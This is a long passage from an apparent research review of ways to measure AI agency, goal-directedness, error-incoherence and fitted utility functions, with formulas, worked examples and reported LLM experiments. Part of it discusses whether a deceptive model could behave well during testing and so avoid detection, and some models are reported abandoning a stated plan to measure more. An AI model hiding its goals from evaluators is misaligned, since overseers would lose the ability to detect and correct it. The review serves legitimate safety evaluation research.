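Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure recovers the correct graph, but the proof needs strong assumptions. Every agent must respond optimally to every change and always break ties in the same way, only decisions may adapt, and the experimenter must be able to rewire any mechanism at will. The procedure also can't separate agents that share a goal. In one example, it assigns the decisions of a human and a helpful robot to a single agent. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* states the main claim more carefully, saying that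 the algorithm finds agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

### The thermostat and its designer

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat isn't an agent. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. The finished policy is frozen and can't adapt, but retraining in the altered environment would produce a different policy, so the agent is the training process. Looking at photographs for ten minutes would not change whether an assistant frozen in this way counts as an agent.

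Ryan Carey, commenting on a forum summary by zac_kenton (2022), also called *Discovering Agents*, objected that the definition doesn't settle what counts as a policy in a physical system. He doubted that there is a right answer to whether a spinal reflex is a policy, or whether an ant fights because it represents a wish to save its queen. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replied that evolution under other conditions would have produced a different reflex. He therefore traced the decision behind the reflex to evolution, much as the thermostat gets its agency from its designers. He also hoped to define "proper agents", which adapt without having to be redesigned or re-evolved. His answer deals with the reflex, but it makes nearly everything shaped by selection or design part of some agent, and it leaves for later the distinction people usually care about, between proper agents and other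 systems.

Carey also worried about how to divide the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms. Everitt replied that when a game is repeated, knowing its ordinary variables is enough to give a natural division. This doesn't work for a single round. MacDermott and colleagues describe a mouse that sees where the cheese is and walks towards it. The procedure finds no agent if the cheese's location is an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, but it finds one if a modeller relabels the location as a mechanism, although the causal structure is the same.

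The verdict also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it and the correctness of its reading. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and a correct reading is its aim. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, or the aim if the modeller leaves out the reading instead. Each description is reasonable. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further and argues that the choice of reference frame is arbitrary for nearly every system. In the forum discussion, Kenton expected that coarser variables would change the number of agents but not whether there are any, though he had no result to support this.

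Even a frame-dependent test can catch mistakes. In an earlier safety proposal, a recommender system would maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. This looked safe in the ordinary diagram, but adding the mechanisms showed a gap. If the developers fitted the user model to data from past users, a change in how people's opinions respond to recommendations would change the predicted clicks and therefore the recommender's policy, which means the system would be adapting to its own influence on people.

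Three of the paper's six authors later described agency as a matter of degree. In an essay on agency and causality, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest measuring how fast a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards and how many kinds of change it can handle. They also propose measuring coherence by the similarity of the goals behind a system's decisions. By that standard, the assistant that wandered off would be less coherent if its ten stray steps depended on which photographs were available while the other eighty depended on the state of the code. The essay gives no formula for these measures.

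### A score for pursuing a given goal

Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, does supply a formula. It measures how much better than chance an observer can predict a policy by supposing that it pursues a given utility function. This requires knowing what behavior to expect from a system pursuing that function, and, as in *Agents and Devices*, the prediction has to allow for mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use the most random policy at each attainable level of expected utility, which avoids any assumption about the system beyond how well it does.

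In a Markov decision process, where what happens next depends only on the current state and action, these policies differ from one another in a single number, the rationality parameter β. For one decision with action *a* in state *s*, the policy is

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,s]\right)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a',s]\right)}.$$

When β is 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the better actions become more likely, until at infinity only the best remain. A negative β favours worse actions. When there are several steps, a value that looks ahead replaces the expected utility in the formula:

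$$Q_t(a\mid s)=\mathbb{E}\left[U_t+\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{a'}\exp\left(\beta\,Q_{t+1}(a'\mid s')\right)\right].$$

Here *s′* is the next state, and the second term is a smoothed version of the best value available from there. MacDermott and colleagues call these policies soft-optimal. If *A* actions are available at each step, the score of a policy π is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\left(\ln\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\ln\frac{1}{A}\right)\right].$$

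The first logarithm measures how well the soft-optimal policy predicts what the system does, and the second subtracts how well random guessing would have done. The formula sums over the steps, but it gives one score for the policy as a whole and uses a single β for the entire episode.

For a known utility function, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Choose a starting value of β, such as 0.
2. Work backwards from the last step to find the value of each action in each state, and turn the values into the soft-optimal policy for that β.
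3. Subtract the expected utility of the soft-optimal policy from that of the real one.
4. Add some multiple of the difference to β, and go back to step 2 until the difference is close to zero.
5. Compute how much better than chance the final soft-optimal policy predicts the real one.

This works because the difference in step 3 is exactly the slope of predictive accuracy with respect to β. Accuracy has only one peak, so the search can't get stuck at a lower one.

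Suppose the mouse that can see the cheese walks towards it with probability 0.8. It gets +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it, so its expected utility is 0.6. At β = 0 the model picks each direction with probability 0.5 and has an expected utility of 0, so β has to rise. If step 4 adds the whole difference, β becomes 0.6 and the model's expected utility becomes 0.54. The next round raises β to about 0.66, and it eventually converges to ln 2, about 0.69, where the model also picks the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log-probability the model gives to the mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing with equal probabilities gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats.

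A mouse that always goes to the cheese does so more often than the model predicts, however large β gets, and its score approaches ln 2, or about 0.69. The mouse that succeeds four times in five scores just over a quarter of that maximum.

### Properties of the score

Utility functions have no natural unit, so multiplying one by 2 or adding 5 to it shouldn't change the measure, but with a fixed β, multiplying would. At β = 1, the average log-probability for the mouse that always finds the cheese is −0.13, but doubling the utilities raises it to −0.018 even though the mouse's behaviour hasn't changed. MEG avoids this because the best β halves when the utilities double, so the predicted behaviour stays the same.

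The score also stays the same when the utility function is multiplied by −1, so a mouse that always walks away from the cheese scores 0.69, just like one that always walks towards it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this because the score shows how unlikely the result is to be an accident, and consistent failure is as unlikely as consistent success. They also offer a version that is negative for any policy that does worse than random. Neither version handles false beliefs well. Suppose a mouse wants the cheese but reliably mistakes left for right. Its unsigned score is the maximum, but only because that score ignores whether the mouse moves towards the cheese or away from it. Its signed score is negative, as it would be for a mouse that wanted to avoid the cheese. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* addresses this problem by decoding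 a model's internal map of its maze and checking the model's moves against both that map and the real maze.

MEG ranges from 0 to the sum of ln *A* over all the decisions. A uniformly random policy scores 0, and a policy scores the maximum if it is the only best or the only worst policy for the utility function. For ninety steps with four possible actions each, the maximum is 90 × ln 4, or about 125 nats. Longer tasks have higher maximums, so a raw score of 20 nats could be close to the maximum in one task and far below it in another.

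If nothing the system does can affect the utility function, the score is 0. All policies then have the same expected utility, and the most random of them is blind guessing, which by definition does no better than chance. A constant utility function therefore also gives a score of 0.

MacDermott and colleagues also proved a theorem about goals that lie further away. Call the distant target *T* and the intermediate variables *S*. If *S* blocks every path between the decisions and *T*, then

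$$\mathrm{MEG}_T\le\mathrm{MEG}_S,$$

where each side uses the utility function over those variables that predicts the behaviour best. A system therefore looks at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate step as towards the final result, never less. The reason is that any utility function over *T* has a stand-in over *S*, which gives each value of *S* the average utility that follows from it. The two functions rank policies identically, so *S* offers every explanation that *T* offers and possibly more.

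A measure of goal-directedness can give different scores for the same behavior, depending on which goal is tested. Suppose a mouse faces three doors, with cheese behind doors 1 and 2, and always picks door 1. If we assume it wants cheese, we predict an even split between doors 1 and 2, which improves on random guessing by only ln 3 − ln 2, or 0.41 nats. If we assume it wants to go through door 1, we predict its choice exactly, and the score is ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

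The condition about paths is essential. The mouse that always follows the cheese scores 0.69 for the cheese but 0 for its final position alone, because it ends up on the left half the time and on the right half the time. The location of the cheese affects both the mouse's move and its success, and final position doesn't block that path. MacDermott and colleagues make a related point about systems that take instructions. If an observer leaves the instruction out of the target variables, an obedient assistant may look aimless because it does different things for different users.

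The theorem lets an observer look for evidence of a goal about next week in what a system does about tomorrow. But it also means that MEG can't distinguish a means from an end when the condition holds. *Discovering Agents* can, in principle, because the experimenter cuts the link between the two and checks whether the system still pursues the means.

### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and heads for the top right, with a cliff along the top edge between them. Wind pushes it one extra square upwards with probability 0.3. The goal gives a reward of +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

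They scored each policy against the environment's own reward and then against an unknown utility function. For the unknown function, a small neural network assigned a utility to each square, and the algorithm adjusted the network and β to predict the policy as well as possible. One set of policies took the best action except for a fixed share of random moves. The policies in another set were optimal for goal regions of different sizes.

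| Policy | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random moves | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random moves | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random moves | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% random moves | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% random moves | 0.008 | 0.091 |

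Both scores fall almost to zero as the moves become random, as one would want. The known-utility score roughly halves with larger goals, because more policies do well and success is therefore weaker evidence of trying. However, the score rises from three squares to four.

The unknown-utility score hardly changes with the size of the goal. An optimal agent with four goal squares still heads for the nearest ones, and a utility function that rewards only those predicts its path better than the reward it was optimal for. So a high score in the right-hand column doesn't mean the algorithm has found the goal the designers set. The algorithm doesn't always find the best-fitting utility function either. In the first row, the unknown-utility score is lower than the known one, which couldn't happen if the search over utility functions were perfect and included the true reward. The search may stop at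 a local maximum, so its result is only a lower bound.

### How the score depends on success

An early critic of the paper pointed out that the top score depends heavily on the best policy being unique, and doubted that the score would fall smoothly for policies that are only nearly optimal. One author replied that the dependence on uniqueness is intended, because a system that follows one of many equally good policies is more likely to be doing so by accident. On the second point, the author recalled, without a proof at hand, that as expected utility increases, the score rises for policies better than random and falls for policies worse than random.

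That recollection is right for Markov decision processes, and it follows from the slope used in the algorithm. Let *u* be the expected utility of the real policy and *u_b* that of the soft-optimal policy with β = *b*. Every policy scores 0 at β = 0, and the slope at each *b* is *u* − *u_b*, so adding up the slopes gives

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\left(\beta u-\int_0^\beta u_b\,db\right).$$

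The policy enters this formula only through *u*, so in a given environment with a known utility function, MEG is a function of performance. It is zero when the policy does as well as random choice and grows as *u* moves away from that point in either direction. The mouse with *u* = 0.6 gets 0.19 whether it errs at random on one trip in five, or finds the cheese every time when it is on the left but only 60 per cent of the time when it is on the right.

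This is awkward for a measure that was supposed to allow for incompetence. A weak chess player who tries hard to win scores low for losing, and one who loses more often than a random player is credited with trying to lose. The same problem helps to explain the sharp drop in CliffWorld from 37.8 to 2.4, assuming that the agent with 10 per cent random moves had the same one-square goal. Soft-optimal agents rarely make serious mistakes, but an agent that sometimes moves at random will make them even at the edge of a cliff. Its expected utility falls a long way, and the soft-optimal model can match that only by becoming much more random everywhere.

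The critic also found a real mistake. The original proof that MEG is never negative didn't work, because the accuracy of a prediction has no lower limit: a confident wrong guess can be arbitrarily costly. The author agreed that the proof was worthless, but not that the result was false, and replaced it. The new argument is simple and sound. Blind guessing is always among the policies that MEG compares, so the best of them can't do worse than guessing. (The proof of the theorem about distant goals still has one set inclusion printed backwards, but its construction is correct.)

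The remaining objection was that MEG can give a high score to an accidental fit. Suppose a rock could have been any of ten sizes and happens to be the only size that seals a certain bottle. If the modeller treats size as the rock's "decision" and a sealed bottle as its goal, the rock gets the maximum score of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Widening the neck of the bottle would show that the fit was accidental, and *Discovering Agents* calls for this kind of experiment. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and suggest running MEG on behaviour under interventions, but they leave this for future work.

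### Small changes, large differences

A modeller has even more influence over MEG through the choice of target variables. If these include the system's own actions, the utility function can again be tailored to the policy, and every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think there would be little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. If the modeller leaves out the variable that the system's goal actually concerns, the score may be close to zero. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that MEG measures the evidence a set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence doesn't show that the system has no goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* denies that the measure is objective at all, because of this kind of dependence on the modeller.

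Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores. Suppose a robot first chooses between two corridors, each with twenty forks, and then earns a point for every correct turn. Two policies both turn correctly at every fork in corridor A and toss a coin at every fork in corridor B. They differ only at the entrance, where the first always chooses A and the second always chooses B. The first scores 20 × ln 2, or 13.9 nats, and the second scores 0. MEG weights each state by how often the policy visits it, so what the second policy would do in corridor A doesn't affect its score.

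An engineer who wants to include that behaviour has to put the robot in corridor A and watch. MEG already requires some information of this kind, because finding the soft-optimal policies requires knowing how the environment would respond to actions the system never took. MacDermott and colleagues had that information for a grid of forty squares, but they warn that the calculation may become intractable in much larger settings.

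## Measures based on performance and consistency across runs

When the utility function is known, MEG depends only on how well a system performs, so a weak chess player who tries hard to win gets a low score. One remedy is to compare a system's performance with what its own abilities would allow, as Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) do in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and they estimate it from many runs. A single run is weak evidence, because luck can make a careless model do well or a careful one do badly. Other researchers also look for goals in aggregated data, by comparing a model's errors across repeated attempts at one task or by collecting its choices between hundreds of possible outcomes.

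### Performance relative to ability

Let *J*(π) be the total reward that a policy π collects in an episode on average, π₀ a policy that acts at random, and Π_c the set of policies with the same relevant abilities *c* as the system. Capability-conditioned goal-directedness, or GD, is

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_c}J(\pi')-J(\pi_0)}.$$

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random stacking gives 15 cm on average, the model's abilities would allow 17 cm, and it actually averages 16.5 cm. It gains 1.5 cm of the possible 2 cm over random stacking, so its GD is 0.75. A second model measures blocks so badly that it could average only 16 cm, which it does. Its GD is 1, although its towers are shorter. A score of 0 means random performance, and a negative score means worse than random. A score above 1 means the experimenters underestimated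 the model's abilities.

The difficult part is estimating what a model could achieve if it fully used its abilities. Everitt and colleagues used tasks made up of subtasks, tested each model on every subtask alone, and simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each subtask equally well there.

The setting is a simple world of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. The model can measure a block's height, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of that height. The model is told in its instructions about the error and that it can measure again. If two blocks are 9 and 9.5 cm high, a model that takes one reading of each will mistake the shorter one for the taller about 35 per cent of the time. With 16 readings of each, that falls to about 6 per cent.

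For the tower task, the simulation works as follows.

1. Ask the model to estimate the height of a single block, with no other task to do, and record its errors over many runs.
2. Take the true block heights from a run of the tower task and add one of the recorded errors to each.
3. Pick the two blocks that now look tallest and record the true height of the tower they make.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the average, which estimates what the model's measuring ability would allow.

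Three other tasks follow the same pattern. In one, the model is given the block heights and must divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal in height as possible. Its subtasks are to list possible arrangements, work out their heights and choose the best. In another, the model must also build the towers, while the environment replaces a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserts a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The last task combines all of this with measuring the blocks.

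### Models that stop measuring too soon

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. On the tasks that involved measuring, these two seemed to score somewhat below 1, though the gap could be due to chance, and most of the other models were clearly below 1.

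The main reason was that the models stopped measuring too soon. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and then built a tower without doing so. The tower was not the best one available.

Goal-directedness (GD) differed from performance in the building task. No model did the task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had GD scores close to 1 because they built about as well in the full task as they did when they only had to build. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but they were no better than other models at the full task, so their GD was lower. Everitt and colleagues found that longer texts alone did not explain such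 drops.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and two further tests gave similar rankings. In one, the model builds a tower of 15 blocks that collapses at a preset height, and it can then give up or start again. Willingness to rebuild matched the goal-directedness ranking except among the Gemini models. The other test counted how many readings a model took when it could stop at any time, and only Gemini 1.5 Flash ranked out of order. That count can mislead because weaker models sometimes get stuck repeating the same action, which looks like persistence.

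Encouragement had a modest effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below what its measuring ability would allow.

Everitt and colleagues take the stable ranking as a sign that goal-directedness is a property of the model more than of the task. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only eight models in one toy environment, on tasks that share subtasks. They would like to see hundreds of tasks in tens of domains. The models are also old, and nobody seems to have rerun the GD tests on newer ones as of December 2026. The closest later work, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B without calculating GD. The model's behaviour changed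 little when the maze was altered without changing its difficulty, but it changed more when irrelevant objects resembled goals.

GD detects only the extra carelessness that appears in the full task, because carelessness in the subtask also lowers its denominator. Suppose a model could build 17 cm towers but is equally careless in the subtask and the full task, and so builds only 16 cm towers. The simulation also puts its ability at 16 cm, so its GD is 1. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they assume short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones. They also measure only the goal in the prompt, but a model that learned in training to finish quickly might stop taking measurements because it is pursuing that goal instead.

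*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* objects that some behavioural definitions count an agent as directed at any outcome it cannot influence, because no other action could do better. GD avoids this problem because its score is undefined when nothing a model can do affects the result, as the numerator and denominator are both zero.

The handling of unfinished runs matters more for an assistant that strays from its task. Everitt and colleagues excluded runs that went on too long, usually past about 100 steps. Such runs were rare for the newer models, but if a model abandoned its task for good, its run would be excluded instead of lowering its score.

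### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

GD measures how far a model falls short, but not whether it falls short in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this consistency in *The Hot Mess of AI* by giving the same model the same question many times and separating the errors that repeat from those that vary.

Let *f* be the model's output in one run, *f̄* its average output over all runs, and *y* the correct output. Since *f* − *y* equals (*f* − *f̄*) + (*f̄* − *y*), squaring it and averaging over runs gives

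$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(f-y)^2]}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{(\bar f-y)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(f-\bar f)^2]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

The cross term disappears because the deviations from an average add up to zero. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, summed over all questions *i*:

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}.$$

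A score of 0 means every error is the same each time, and a score of 1 means the errors cancel out on average.

For software tasks, Hägele and colleagues apply this to unit tests, small automatic checks that code either passes (1) or fails (0). If a model's code passes a test with probability *p*, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the variance by the error leaves *p*. On a single test, then, error-incoherence is just the pass rate. A model that passes 999 times in 1,000 scores 0.999, almost the maximum, and a model that always fails scores 0. (A model that never fails has no error to divide, so its score is undefined.)

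With several tests, error-incoherence depends on how failures are spread across them. A model that passes each of 100 tests 99 per cent of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.99. Another model always passes 99 of the tests and always fails the other one, so its error-incoherence is 0. Both models fail 1 per cent of the time overall.

For multiple-choice questions, the models gave a probability for each answer, and the main measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. The average *f̄* here is a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, and the variance is the average divergence of single runs from it. For example, if a question has two options and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.9 in half of its runs and 0.4 in the rest, the average error is 0.51 nats. Of this, 0.34 is bias and 0.17 is variance, so the error-incoherence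 is about 0.33.

### Length, difficulty and size

The experiments date from summer 2025 and used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, an open family of models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, 500 software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about how a model would react to events such as being disconnected. Each model answered each question at least 30 times.

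Error-incoherence rose on all of these tasks as models reasoned longer or took more actions, though the size of the effect varied. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose fastest, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less. On GPQA, all sizes of Qwen3 had nearly the same curve, although the larger ones answered more questions correctly.

Questions that take longer also tend to be harder, and models make more mistakes on harder questions. More mistakes don't necessarily raise the share of error that is random, though one commenter thought they must and that the result was therefore trivial. On a single unit test, more failures mean a lower pass rate and therefore a lower error-incoherence. The score can rise with difficulty only if the added failures vary from run to run.

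Hägele and colleagues also controlled for difficulty by splitting the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence on GPQA and SWE-bench, though the two groups were about equally accurate. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the models. A short chain of reasoning may justify only one or two answers to a question, while a long one can make more of them look plausible. The experiment doesn't rule this out, so the correlation between reasoning length and error-incoherence is much better established than any explanation of it.

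Giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, and averaging several answers lowered it a lot. With 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, the variance of the averaged answer fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. If bias and variance each contribute 0.1 to the error at first, averaging 32 answers cuts the variance to about 0.003 and the error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.03. An agent that acts in the world can seldom do this. For example, it can't send 32 versions of an email and average them.

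As Qwen3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Part of this pattern may again result from how the measure is calculated. A small model fails the hardest questions nearly every time, which counts as consistent error. A larger model that sometimes gets them right will score as more incoherent because it has improved. On easy questions, a large model's remaining errors may come from a few questions it always gets wrong.

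In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to copy the steps of a program that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. The larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so their error-incoherence rose. The paper also includes an earlier survey, in which some people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and others ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But coherence in the survey meant how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour, which is a different property from error-incoherence.

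### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

The paper at first called its measure "incoherence", and it took the results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum user RobertM objected that the technical term has little to do with the ordinary one. In his example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of more than 0.99, but it almost never goes wrong and could still pursue a goal very effectively. Another commenter added that the best strategy is sometimes random. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors makes different moves in identical situations, and a measure that treats one move as correct would count this as incoherence.

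One co-author accepted that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised versions use "error-incoherence". Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, replied to the other points. He argued that the measure is designed to separate the kind of error from the amount. He said AI companies work hard to reduce total error but make no real effort to control how it divides into bias and variance, so the division is an open question even for very capable models. He also thought that RobertM's nearly perfect model would be reassuring, because any goal it pursued against its training would differ from one run to the next.

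The first reply correctly describes what the measure does, which is why the name had to change. The second is more doubtful, because a model can vary between runs and still have a firm goal within each one. For example, if a model picks one of ten wrong goals at random at the start of each run and pursues it competently to the end, its errors are almost all variance.

RobertM also distinguished between errors caused by a lack of ability and errors caused by a tendency to pursue something else. In the experiment with small networks, the smallest ones lost the path and got stuck. Some of that error counts as bias, but nothing suggests that these networks had a different goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the distinction was unclear to him, since a lack of ability can itself cause a tendency. GD was designed to make this distinction by dividing by what the system is able to do, while error-incoherence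 has no equivalent step.

They also disagreed about deceptive models. Sohl-Dickstein said that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would show up as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. RobertM worried that such a model would behave well during testing, so the calculation would include only its innocent random errors. Sohl-Dickstein's answer holds only if the tests include situations where the model acts on its real goal.

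RobertM thought most of the experiments showed error-incoherence staying level or falling as models grew. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that it rose in two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison. Those two are the survey and the small networks, so the evidence from language models remains mixed. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between model size and error-incoherence inconsistent and describe the effect of longer tasks as their most robust finding.

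Error-incoherence also merges failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction after thousands of words of other work, fail to look up a fact it could have found with one search, or have all the relevant information and weigh it badly. Any of these failures can vary between runs. An experimenter could separate them by repeating the instruction just before the decision, or by prompting the agent to look for more information, and checking which failures disappear.

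### From choices to a utility function

A third approach uses questions that have no correct answer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers used 500 outcomes and asked each question with the options in both orders, since models often favour one position.

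They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the answers. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the model picks whichever outcome happens to have the higher utility at that moment. The gap between the two utilities then has an average of *d* = μ(*x*) − μ(*y*) and a variance of *s*² = σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*), and the probability that the model picks *x* is

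$$\Pr(\text{picks }x)=\Phi(d/s),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average utilities are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or 84 per cent. Fitting the utilities means finding the averages and variances that best match the recorded choices.

A good fit is harder to get here than when a utility function can be designed to make any policy optimal. The function can depend only on the outcomes, and it has to fit the 124,750 pairs that 500 outcomes form with 1,000 numbers. Mazeika and colleagues also tested the fitted function on choices they had left out of the fitting. It was more accurate for models with higher scores on MMLU, their measure of capability.

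More capable models also had firmer preferences and fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1 per cent. A more capable model's utility for a gamble was closer to the average utility of the possible results. In 20 short scenarios, more capable models valued intermediate states more nearly in proportion to their chance of leading to a good outcome, but this effect disappeared when the stated probabilities were unrealistic.

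Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the models have value systems, some of them disturbing. In GPT-4o's choices, for example, one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones. The link to behaviour was weaker. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest of the models chose the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time.

### Do the preferences hold up?

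Fitting a fixed list of choices doesn't show that a preference extends to new cases. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. For example, an outcome about protecting a species could range from feeble to very strong protection. They compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A coherent model should never become less likely to choose an outcome over the same alternative as that outcome becomes more desirable.

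On average, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-step sequences passed this test. Performance didn't rise steadily with model size in the GPT-5.4 family, but letting the models reason first improved it at every size.

| GPT-5.4 version | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict because a single dip anywhere in the sequence counts as a failure. If each of the six steps had an independent 92 per cent chance of going the right way, about 60 per cent of sequences would pass. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time, so the overall order looks real, and the contradictions are mostly in the fine detail. The test can also be too lenient, because a model that ignores the improvements produces a flat sequence, which passes.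 Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1 per cent, but its curves were notably flat, and it had the smallest share of sequences with a reliable trend.

It is therefore unsettled whether coherence grows with capability. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models and found that it does. The models had to carry out the tasks they chose, so their choices were somewhat more than stated opinions. Ajayi and colleagues note that companies often train small models on the output of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

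A more serious challenge is that a model may rank outcomes consistently without working to bring them about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the utility fitting on seven newer models and predicted 94.4 per cent of the held-out choices. They then gave each model writing tasks, framed as a competition in which the sponsor of the best entry would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other models compared the entries without being told which kind of outcome each was written for.

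Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, no better than chance. The models could have written better, because work written after a direct appeal to make an effort won 76.8 per cent. When the money would go to a harmful cause, their work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against work with no sponsor. Consequences therefore had some effect on effort, but the judges detected no effect from the finer ranking that the utility function captures.

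This may depend on the kind of effort. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task earns a donation, how long models persist depends on who receives it. Persisting only requires a model to take more steps, whereas writing better requires it to change the quality of its output, so preferences might affect persistence without affecting quality. Until someone tests both on the same models and outcomes, a good utility fit is evidence of how a model answers questions about outcomes, but only weak evidence of what it will work for.

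### High on one measure, low on another

GD measures how fully a system uses its abilities, error-incoherence measures how much its errors vary between attempts, and utility fitting tests whether its choices agree with a single preference ranking. People call all three coherence, or treat them as signs of it, but a system can appear fully coherent on one measure and not at all on another.

If a coding model's work passes a certain test with probability *p*, random code never passes, and the model's abilities would let it pass every time, then its GD and its error-incoherence are both *p*. A model that passes 99 per cent of the time is therefore rated both 99 per cent goal-directed and 99 per cent incoherent.

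Conversely, a model can be consistent but careless. Suppose it always builds the same 16 cm tower from the same blocks, when it could build a 17 cm tower and random stacking averages 15 cm. Its GD is 0.5 and its error-incoherence is 0. A chess program that plays to its full strength has a GD of 1 at chess, but if it chose between outcomes unrelated to chess by flipping a coin, no utility function would fit its choices. A model could also rank all 500 outcomes without any cycles, yet do no better than chance at any task meant to achieve them.

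None of these measures shows when a lapse occurs. If the reward counts only finished code, the assistant that spent ten of its ninety steps on photographs but finishes the code in every run has a GD of 1 and no errors to analyse. If the photographs make it miss the deadline in one run out of ten, its GD and its error-incoherence are both 0.9. An assistant that never leaves its task but makes a fatal typing error in one run out of ten gets the same two scores.

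## The case for measuring step by step

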